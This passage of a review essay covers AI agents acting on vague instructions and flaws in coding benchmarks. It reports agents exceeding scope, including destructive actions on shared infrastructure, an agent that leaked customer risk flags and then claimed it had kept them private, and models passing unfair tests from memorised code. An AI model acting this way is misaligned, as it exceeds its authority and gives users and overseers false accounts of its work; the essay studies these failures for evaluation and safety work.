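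Vague intent had a smaller effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 50.9% at the clearest level to 29.4% at the vaguest. The potential for damage had almost no effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, and safe success was about 43% in both cases. This suggests that agents paid little attention to how much damage a mistake could do. However, the test of damage is weaker than the other two because it has only two levels and changes the wording but not the environment. An agent that inspected the environment would have found the same files and services in both cases.

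How often agents exceeded the necessary scope depended heavily on the kind of system. In seven of the nine areas of work, a task changes one contained object, such as a branch or a build folder, and agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where the agent works through settings that many services share. Agents were not holding back where errors spread furthest. They acted in about 90% of infrastructure runs, including the 12.6% that were safe successes, compared with about 65% of runs overall.

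Agents that stopped almost never refused outright. They asked a question or ended with a plan, a trial run or no useful message. Ji and colleagues recommend a harness with a built-in way to ask the user questions, because Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and only 10.5% in OpenCode. But their results do not show that the extra questions prevented violations. The violation rate was 32.6% in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, and the safe success rate was ten percentage points lower in Codex. The model seems to have asked more often in cases where it would have succeeded or stopped anyway.

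Ji and colleagues describe the rates as a lower bound for agents working without approval. Violations should be less common in deployment, where a person would often have to approve risky commands and the agent might know more about the organisation. None of the five configurations used one of today's strongest models. The effect of an unclear target is large enough to be convincing, but the exact rates are a poor estimate of how often deployed agents cause damage.

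### Exposing private data in ordinary work

An agent can also exceed its authority by passing on information. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published a joint test of this risk. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 routine tasks with no attacker, such as welcoming new employees, answering customers and writing public help pages. They looked for five kinds of failure:

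- not recognising sensitive data
- giving information to the wrong audience
- breaking a data policy
- using or revealing more data than the task needs
- entering systems or records outside the task

In one task, the agent has to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The meeting notes contain an internal reminder to consider suing the other company. The agent must pass this reminder to its own colleagues but keep it out of anything the other company receives.

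Each institute wrote six of the tasks and built its own software to run all 12. Both tested the same three unnamed models ten times per task, for a total of 720 runs. A judging model checked the full record of each run against a list of yes-or-no criteria for correctness and safety. If an agent never reached the step where it could leak something, the judge marked the safety criterion as not applicable, so it could not earn a good safety score by failing early.

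Depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute, 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were fully correct and fully safe. The agents met 74.2% to 93.5% of the individual correctness criteria and 80.0% to 100% of the safety criteria, so most failed runs contained only a few errors. However, a single error, such as leaking a password, can matter more than everything the agent did right.

Agents that completed a task correctly did not always do so safely. In another task, a customer asks about a late delivery and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which are confidential. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third met every safety criterion but was slightly less accurate.

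The results also depended on the test software. On Singapore's six tasks, the third model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but 35.0% of Korea's. Almost all of the gap came from correctness, since the model was fully safe in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's.

In some of these failures, the agent guessed wrong about what it was allowed to do. In a few runs, agents made up an email address instead of looking it up in the staff database. This is the kind of wrong target that Ji and colleagues counted. Other tasks included a written policy on what the agent could share, so the agent didn't need to guess.

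In the refund task, a customer wants a refund for faulty headphones, but the company's records flag the customer as a risk, and its policy requires a supervisor to decide. One agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the risk flags. It then listed them in a message to the customer and afterwards reported that it had kept them private. The agent already knew about the restriction, so being better at inferring it would not have helped.

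### Evidence of a goal or a limit on authority

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had read routine instructions as permission for steps that nobody had approved. Whether such an agent has misbehaved depends partly on what an instruction is for. One view, which TiGanEval tests, is that an instruction is evidence of a goal, and the agent should serve that goal even where the wording is incomplete or wrong. The other is that an instruction grants limited authority, and the agent should stay within that authority even when going further would help.

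*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) supports the second view. It collects 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its instruction authorised. It treats leaving the assigned scope as harmful to the relationship between user and agent, even if nothing else goes wrong. A user who can't predict what an agent will access or change has to supervise it more closely, which removes much of the benefit of delegating. The benchmark built from these cases includes 14 kinds of pressure that lead agents to overstep. Nine of them come from the environment rather than the user's instructions or settings, so careful wording can't prevent every case.

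Suppose the agent repairing the payment module discovers that 40 customers paid twice last week. It has access to the payment service for testing, so it could refund them at once, but that access does not give it the authority to do so. The case for refunds is strong if the instruction is evidence of a goal, because the user wants the shop to charge each order once. But if the instruction limits the agent's authority, refunds fall outside it, because the user asked only for a module. Refunds also move money, and a colleague may already have repaid some of these customers.

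A defender of the first view can answer that the user also wants to control who issues refunds, so a good reading of the user's goals would include that limit. That is fair, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do when nothing indicates where the limit lies. The ask-or-assume rule favours asking here, because a wrong refund is hard to recover and a question takes minutes. The agent should finish the module, list the 40 orders and let the user decide.

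The second view is compatible with the original instruction to "pay again", even though that instruction authorises charges that would harm customers. Being authorised to make the charges doesn't oblige the agent to make them, so it can leave the paid orders alone and tell the user why. Evaluators may still disagree about an agent that charges everyone again as requested. The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) covers whether an agent kept to its instruction, not whether the instruction was wise. The agent would pass that kind of audit but fail a test of whether it served the user.

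Considering the goal of an instruction can also limit what the agent should do. "Clean up this folder" arguably authorizes the agent to act on all five files in the earlier scenario. The credentials backup is safe only if the agent considers what the user would want to keep.

Emergencies are harder for both views. Suppose the new module is already charging customers twice while the user is asleep. Switching off the module only undoes the agent's own work, and few users would object, but a strict limit on authority could forbid it. Closing the whole checkout would also stop the double charges, and a focus on the goal could seem to justify that, even though it would stop every sale.

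### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, warns against both errors. The October 2026 version, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that a model that "follows instructions only literally" is least useful in the cases its users did not foresee, but that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's agency "by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but it must not act as if they had already made the choice it expects them to make. On that principle, the payment agent has to ask about refunds even if it correctly predicts that the user will agree.

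The Spec also covers what a model infers from memories, files and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that the model should keep what the user said separate from what it concluded. Preferences it infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one with new bank details. The user gave it general permission, but the new details are a reason to doubt that the permission still applies.

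In the version of the Spec published a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) already told models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask where appropriate. Users can now explicitly waive the rule that models should control and disclose side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz regrets this change and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. As KIberblick notes, OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully follow the Spec.

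In Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec consists of principles and rules of action. A document that emphasises character leaves more to the model's judgement about how far a request extends.

### Acting on restrictions and confirming permissions

As a compromise, agents could follow the restrictions they infer but confirm the permissions they infer. An agent that suspects a backup is important would leave it alone, while one that thinks it is allowed to issue refunds would ask first. The argument for this is that wrongly inferring a permission may cause permanent damage, while wrongly inferring a restriction leaves some work undone until the user tells the agent to continue.

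Leaving work undone can also do harm, especially if the user doesn't know. An agent that wrongly decides to leave the live system alone may report that the payment fault is fixed while customers still pay twice. Agents that follow this rule therefore need to tell the user which restrictions they assumed.

A more serious difficulty is that a requirement often implies permission for the steps needed to meet it. To charge for each order only once, the agent may need to add a field to the order database. If it asks about every such step, users may stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who almost always click "yes" are likely to miss a request they should refuse.

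Sorting actions by type does not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven went too far. Both groups included spending money, sending messages and deleting things. A policy of asking before every payment would interrupt the user for purchases that were part of the task. It would also miss one of the seven excessive actions, in which the agent read the user's bank records to help with a travel budget.

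The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* is more practical. It has a separate label for changes that the task makes necessary, so the new database field need not count as overreach. If an extra step is reversible, an agent that did not ask first still gets credit for clearly disclosing it and explaining how to undo it. Disclosure afterwards is not enough for a deletion without a backup or a message to an outsider. Under this guide, the agent has far fewer questions to ask the user, and they concern the actions where a mistake would matter most.

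Even this version depends on abilities that the agents in UnderSpecBench lacked. An agent that picks one of several "old" branches probably doesn't realise that it has inferred a permission, and those agents hardly reacted to signs that a mistake would be irreversible. Ji and colleagues therefore also propose safeguards outside the model. The harness could require confirmation for broad or irreversible commands, and the operating system could block the most destructive ones. These safeguards could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. They would help less in the refund task, where the agent was allowed to write to the customer and the violation was in the content of its message.

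## Tests that require what the instruction never said

An agent can find the missing information, ask good questions and stay within its authority, and still fail because the grader checks for a requirement nobody told it about. In the payment example, an agent that charges every order exactly once still fails if it puts the module in any file other than retry.py.

### How a bug report and its tests come apart

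Programming benchmarks are prone to this fault because of how researchers build them. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and is the source of SWE-bench Verified, takes its issues from 12 open-source Python projects that had already resolved them. For each issue, a developer had submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the code) with tests showing that the change worked. The benchmark grades the agent's work with those tests, which the agent never sees.

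The developer wrote those tests for one fix, so they may refer to a function the developer invented, or to the wording of a message that the project's members agreed on while discussing the pull request. This causes no trouble within the project, where the tests and the fix arrive together, but it becomes a problem when the same tests are used to grade a different fix for the same issue.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it, and asks whether they have missed something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work. The developers decided to phase it out instead, and their test requires a warning with exact wording, including the version in which support for the setting will end. They chose that wording in a discussion the agent cannot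 read.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating, so one serious objection was enough to exclude it. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

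### Two tasks that survived the screening

Flawed tasks got past even this strict rule. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two in detail.

One example comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, which includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that say what kind of value a variable holds. The issue includes a short piece of code and the output the user wanted. The developer who fixed it wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the test file imports that function by name. If the agent's solution has no function of that name in the same place, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, even if the agent's diagrams are exactly what the user wanted.

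The other comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function nthroot_mod looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is divisible by p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function misses it, according to the issue. The pull request fixed this fault and two others that users had reported separately, and also made the function work when p is not prime. Its tests cover all three issues, but the benchmark's instruction contains the text of only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two faults.

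The Pylint test requires a specific name for an internal function, which no user needs because the name doesn't affect the diagrams. The SymPy tests require extra behaviour that is useful and that people had requested, but the agent's instruction didn't mention it. OpenAI originally called the Pylint kind of test "narrow" and the SymPy kind "wide". It later renamed them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", which moves the blame in the SymPy case from the test to the instruction. The benchmark's makers could fix the SymPy task either by deleting the tests for the two issues missing from the instruction or by adding those issues to it.

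### How much of SWE-bench Verified is flawed

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks. Of the audited tasks, 35.5% had tests that enforced particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests of functions that the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

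These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard to pass. Tests that reject correct work make tasks harder to pass, so they are more common in this group than in the full benchmark. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. Some of those may also have unfair tests that o3 passed anyway, for example by happening to choose the same name as the developer.

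A model can also pass an unfair test if its training data contained the answer. The projects in SWE-bench are public, so that data is likely to include their code and release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task from Django, a framework for building websites, require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

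An unfair test can favour a model that has seen the project's later history over a model that programs better but has not seen it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less evidence of memorised solutions.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation did not last long. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, date the report to July 2026. An automatic filter compared the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and picked out 286 tasks that looked faulty, which then went through two separate reviews.

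In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could read the project and run its tests, so they could distinguish a vague instruction that nearby code makes clear from one that leaves out something the agent being tested cannot find. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

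These figures are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from February, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is the 16.4% minimum. By these counts, the intended replacement had a larger share of broken tasks than SWE-bench Verified, although the February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed and so probably missed others.

Some of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro have weak tests that let incomplete work pass, rather than hidden requirements. Weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' most common complaint for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' total is about 25% and the agents' is about 23%, so the two groups disagreed mainly about weak tests.

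Models can also pass some of the "broken" tasks. In eight months, the pass rate of the best models on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers rejected 249 tasks, which leaves 482, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 of the rejected ones. Weak tests can explain about 69 of these passes. In the other 36 or more, the model met a demand that the engineers thought unfair, or got past a misleading instruction. It may have guessed correctly or remembered the original code, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

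Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, reached similar conclusions with a fully automatic auditor based on Claude Opus 4.7. It flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks as seriously flawed without access to OpenAI's post. Across 168 benchmarks in many fields, it found major faults in 25.7% of tasks, but in only 14.1% of coding tasks. These faults include wrong answer keys and faulty environments as well as hidden requirements. When people checked a sample of 56 major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%.

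### Searching the tests for unstated names

Reviewers must read and judge each task, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) takes a narrower approach, a static audit, in which a program examines the tests without running them. For every scored test, the program lists the names, file paths and fixed text that the test depends on, and classifies each by whether an agent could have learned or inferred it. It works for five programming languages. On examples held back for checking, its precision was 89.2%, so about one in nine of its findings was a false alarm, and its recall was 92.9%, so it missed about one in 14 real cases.

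Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark in which an agent develops a project through a series of milestones that build on one another. The instructions are long, averaging about 1,350 words per milestone by Cuadron and Gupta's figures, but 25 of the 98 graded milestones contained a test that depended on a name or path that the instruction did not state and the agent could not infer.

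These gaps seem to make failure more likely. Ding compared build units, the parts of a project that compile together, in 35 published runs. Units whose tests depended on a name missing from the instruction failed in 80.6% of runs, while comparable units failed in 48.4%. This difference does not prove that the missing names caused the failures, since the affected units might also be harder to program. Ding therefore withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled, so one missing name can make an entire unit fail however good the rest of the code is.

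Agents still passed the affected units in 19.4% of runs. According to Ding, the hidden dependencies favour agents that reproduce the names in the original project. An agent might do this from memory or because it tends to choose the same names as the developers, and neither is much use to someone who only needs the software to work.

Removing the affected tests changed scores within individual projects but left the ranking of agents largely intact. Readers can therefore still rely on the ranking to choose between two agents, but anyone who treats a score as the share of work an agent can complete will underestimate that share.

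Ding also audited four other benchmarks and found that the problem depended on how their makers had written the tasks. A third or more of the tasks had hidden dependencies when the instructions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. Benchmark makers can evidently avoid most unstated names if they check for them. The audit cannot find every hidden requirement, however. The SymPy tests call a function that the issue names, but they require behaviour that the issue does not describe.

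Graders outside programming can have the same fault. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark in which agents use tools to help a simulated user. The grader compares the final state of a database with the correct one, but it also requires certain strings in the agent's reply. Only the database comparison works in any language. An agent could make all the right changes and still fail because it described them in different words.

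### The dispute over hidden requirements

Nobody defends requiring a function to be called get_annotation when the instruction never gives that name. Researchers disagree, however, about tests for behaviour that a user would want but did not mention.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, take a strict position: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the instruction requires a program to read all valid JSON, a common data format, a test may use a JSON file the agent has never seen. If the instruction specifies JSON and CSV, a test should not also require YAML, a third format. If the program must log an error, a test should not require exact wording that the instruction does not give. On this view, a benchmark measures how well an agent does the stated task, and a requirement that appears only in the tests is not part of that task.

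Du and colleagues audited CooperBench, in which two agents each add a feature to the same project and succeed only if both features pass their tests. One test required YAML support when the task mentioned only JSON and CSV. Another required the words "Editing failed", and a third used a parameter called "compression" when the instruction called it "compress". They distinguished these definite defects from ambiguities, where several behaviours fit the instruction but the tests accept only one. For example, one instruction did not specify what should happen when a program tries to remove a filter that does not exist, but the tests required the program to continue without an error.

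The audit found 38 faults, which affected 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs of features because each feature appears in several pairs. Du and colleagues excluded all 183, which helped their own system, Relic, which organises teams of agents. Before any exclusions, Relic passed 63.0% of the pairs for which it had results, and the strongest rival passed 63.5% of the same pairs. Relic led 71.6% to 70.7% with only the definite defects excluded, and 79.1% to 74.4% with all 183 pairs excluded.

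Many of the excluded tasks were possible, since the rival had passed 54 of the 183 excluded pairs and Relic only 21. The two systems used different models, and the rival's model may have been better at guessing what the tests required. Du and colleagues published the results under all three policies, which lets readers see the effect. But they ran their audit alongside their own experiments, and an auditor with no system in the comparison would be more convincing.

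The objection to their rule is that it stops benchmarks from testing a skill that users need. Suppose the tests in the payment example did check for double charges. Under a strict reading of the rule, the instruction would then have to say "charge each order exactly once". The agent would no longer have to work out that requirement from the logs, which is what the user could not do. A benchmark that stated every requirement would also not reveal the large drop in success that agents showed under TiGanEval's partial instructions.

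Some benchmarks hide requirements on purpose. In *OCTAVE* (2026), agents build browser games from a description with six stated requirements, and the grader also checks four hidden ones, which cover matters such as boundary cases and how parts of the game affect each other. The hidden requirements must follow from the existing design, so agents can't be penalised for leaving out an unrelated feature.

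ProgramBench goes further, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a modified version of the benchmark. The agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The documentation leaves much of the behaviour unstated, but the agent can run the original to see what it does. The four models in the original study used 23% to 34% of their actions for this.

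The two positions are fairly close. Du and colleagues accept that "all valid JSON" requires a program to handle cases the instruction never lists, so they expect some inference. Supporters of hidden requirements do not want agents to guess the names of functions. The two sides disagree about how much an agent should have to work out for itself, and whether the evidence may come from the project or only from the instruction.

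### Inferability as the dividing line

A common answer is that a hidden requirement is fair if a competent worker could infer it. OpenAI uses this criterion in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which counts a prompt as underspecified only if the tests enforce a requirement that the prompt omits and that is "not reasonably inferable". The criterion gives sensible results when two further requirements are added to the payment example.

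| Hidden requirement | Does the user need it? | Could the agent find it? | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each order exactly once | Yes | Yes, in the request logs | The agent missed or misread the evidence |
| Give up after three attempts, as the user has agreed with the bank | Yes | Only by asking | The agent did not ask, or had nobody to ask |
| Name the file in the same style as its neighbours | A little | Yes, from the other files | The agent ignored the project's conventions |
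| Call the file retry.py | No | No | Nothing about the agent's ability |

The table also shows that a requirement is not always fair to test just because an agent could infer it. An agent could infer the naming style, but a test that fails an otherwise perfect module over its name gives a small matter too much weight. Requiring the limit of three attempts is fair only in a benchmark where the agent can ask someone who knows the answer.

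Many requirements are harder to classify. *TestJack* (2026), another audit of coding benchmarks, divides a reference solution's behaviour into what the instruction states, what it implies and what is incidental, and finds the implied part hardest to judge. Wang and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by separating major faults, which make a task unsolvable, from minor ones, which can be overcome with enough expertise in the field. People fully confirmed only 63% of a sample of the auditor's minor findings, compared with 73% of its major ones.

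The verdict also depends on what information the auditor has. Wang and colleagues mostly gave the auditor only the task and its tests. For some benchmarks, they also gave it records of agents' attempts, and it found more major faults. On average, only 53% of the major faults found with the records had counted as major without them.

### How BOBA checks for missing requirements

Cuadron and Gupta describe one of the most thorough attempts to apply the criterion. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write each instruction from the developers' tests rather than use the original issues, and told it to name every function that the tests call and leave out anything that they do not check. This brings the stated requirements into line with the tested ones but not with the true ones, because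 the instruction now also omits anything the developers forgot to test.

To see whether the instructions were sufficient, Cuadron and Gupta had models attempt the tasks without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 tried each task eight times, and GPT-5.6-Sol then tried the ones Opus never solved, also eight times each. Together they solved 78% of the instructions in the final benchmark. A success is good evidence that an instruction contains enough information, but it is not proof, because the projects are public and a model may remember the code. A failure is weaker evidence that information is missing, because the task may be difficult. Cuadron and Gupta therefore kept 575 unsolved instructions in which two models had looked for omissions and found none. They call these tasks "hard but fair".

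Three models from different companies, GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, then reviewed 6,688 instructions, including many that did not make it into the final benchmark. Each model had the code and the hidden tests but not the developers' solution. It judged whether the instruction described all the publicly relevant behaviour a competent engineer would need to pass the tests, without dictating how the code should work internally. An instruction stayed in the benchmark only if all three models accepted the same text.

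The reviewers agreed on 74.6% of the instructions in the first round. For the other 1,699, they listed 8,539 missing details, and models used these lists to rewrite the instructions for another round of review. Cuadron and Gupta discarded 62 instructions that the reviewers still could not agree on.

The three reviewers answered the same question with the same material, but in the first round GLM-5.2 objected to 10.6% of the instructions, Claude Fable 5 to 12.0% and GPT-5.6 to 21.5%. The share of unfair tasks that an audit reports therefore depends a good deal on the reviewer. Requiring unanimous approval protects agents from unfair tests, but it also means that instructions must be explicit enough to satisfy the strictest reviewer. Such a benchmark is much less suited to measuring how agents fill in gaps than how they carry out clear requests.

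All three reviewers could also see the tests. A reader who already knows the answer may find a faint hint sufficient, just as annotators with hindsight may overestimate what an agent could have predicted. One result suggests that this did little damage. In the main experiment, agents passed the tasks that no model had solved in the blind attempts only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the tasks that at least one had solved. Some instructions for the previously unsolved tasks had been rewritten in the meantime, which may explain part of the improvement. Cuadron and Gupta have no human judgements yet to compare with the models' verdicts, but they plan to have two people assess each of 80 requests without knowing how the agents did.

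Since reviewers disagree, readers of a score need to see what the tests assumed. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements behind its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A reader who thinks agents should notice double charges could then count a test for them and ignore one that requires retry.py. But a published list of hidden requirements may end up in the next models' training data, and those models could then meet the requirements from memory, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with Django's edit_only. Benchmark makers could limit this by publishing the requirements only for tasks they are about to retire.

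## Tests that pass work the user would reject

Tests can also have the opposite flaw and pass faulty work. The colleague's tests in the payment example accept a module that charges customers twice, because they never simulate a lost confirmation. Some agents get faulty work past tests by exploiting them, but an agent can write this module in good faith.

*AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, calculates how likely a faulty program is to pass randomly chosen tests. If a program fails on a share ε of possible inputs, it passes k random tests with probability (1 − ε)^k. Suppose the bank's confirmation fails to arrive for one payment in 1,000. A module that charges twice in those cases would pass 100 random test payments about 90% of the time. Hand-picked tests can do much better, because a tester who thinks of the missing confirmation needs only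 one test to catch the fault. But a tester who misunderstands the problem in the same way as the user can miss the fault however many tests they write.

Benchmark tests sometimes miss even requirements that the instruction states. *TestJack* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task in which Navidrome, a music server, has to record the image files that belong to each album. The instruction explicitly requires a new database column for them. The benchmark grades the work with a single test, which checks whether a folder scan finds the file cover.jpg. GPT-5.6-Sol passed with code that finds the images but never creates the column, so the server has nowhere to save them. Navidrome's own older tests fail on this code with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

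### What maintainers would accept

The most direct way to find out whether passing work is good enough is to ask the people who would have to use it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review agents' work on SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintains pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches, or sets of code changes, by agents running on five models, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes.

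METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their code years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points on which maintainers disagree.

To allow for this, METR divides each agent's acceptance rate by the human rate. If maintainers would accept an agent's work on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%, or half the human rate. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. METR reports that test scores exceed maintainer acceptance rates by an average of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. These two gaps imply the following averages.

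| | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4% | 24.2 points |

METR's summary says that roughly half of passing patches are unacceptable even after the adjustment. Based on the averages, the share is about 42%, compared with 61% before the adjustment.

The human rate is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't account for this. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, so there is a gap, but its size is uncertain. It appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

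The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict with agents and people. They could sometimes have guessed from the style of the code whether an agent wrote a patch, or recognised a human patch that was already part of their project. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept new tests from a person without further explanation if the project's automatic checks passed. Only 61.5% said the same about new tests from an AI, and respondents were also less willing to accept an AI's version of every other type of change. A similar bias among METR's maintainers would make the gap look larger than it is.

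Other features of the study favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch come with its own tests, and removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches before the review.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. A third group worked but was poorly written, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

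Faults in the third group matter less to someone who only runs the program, but maintainers have to read and change the code for years. A project's standards are mostly inferable requirements, since an agent can see them in the neighbouring files. SWE-bench's tests run the code without checking how it is written, so they cannot detect these faults.

The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its rejected patches more often had only code quality problems. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Claude models. A test score does not reflect these differences, even though a patch that needs tidying is much closer to usable than one that does not work.

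METR's study measures how often an agent's first draft is good enough. Each agent had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. METR therefore doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and several generations of stronger models have appeared since.

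It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence that the gap is growing, which may overstate its strength.

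### Writing stronger tests in advance

Because maintainers also reject patches for their style, METR's gap doesn't show how often passing code does the wrong thing. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this by adding tests to SWE-bench Verified and regrading old patches.

The method has two stages, both using GPT-5. In the first, the model writes new tests from the issue, the reference solution and the existing tests. A program then traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for any that no test has run. But a test can run a faulty line and still pass, so in the second stage the model writes wrong versions of the reference solution that pass the existing tests, and then writes tests to catch them.

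One task concerns a file format for astronomical data that uses the word NO for a missing value. The program should accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. One wrong version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the existing tests contained only the first two.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. In one Django task, a "Save as new" button should appear for anyone with permission to add records. One agent's patch also required permission to change records. It passed because none of the original tests covered a user who could only add records. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and classed 46% as errors in logic, like this one, and 29% as incomplete fixes.

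Some of the new tests were too strict. In one pytest task, the reference solution happened to shorten text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit although the issue didn't. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53, and corrected the tests before calculating the 19.78%. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original total.

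The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The top agent, which ran the model Doubao-Seed-Code in the TRAE harness, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 agents changed rank, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the leaderboard may not reflect the agents' true abilities.

The top agents were so close together, however, that small changes could reorder them. Only 12 tasks separated first from fifth place before regrading, and 16 after. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that worked through a plain command line and had originally scored from 8.0% to 74.4%. Their scores also fell, but no model moved more than three places. Weak tests therefore make it hard to choose between the leading agents, but large differences in ability are still visible.

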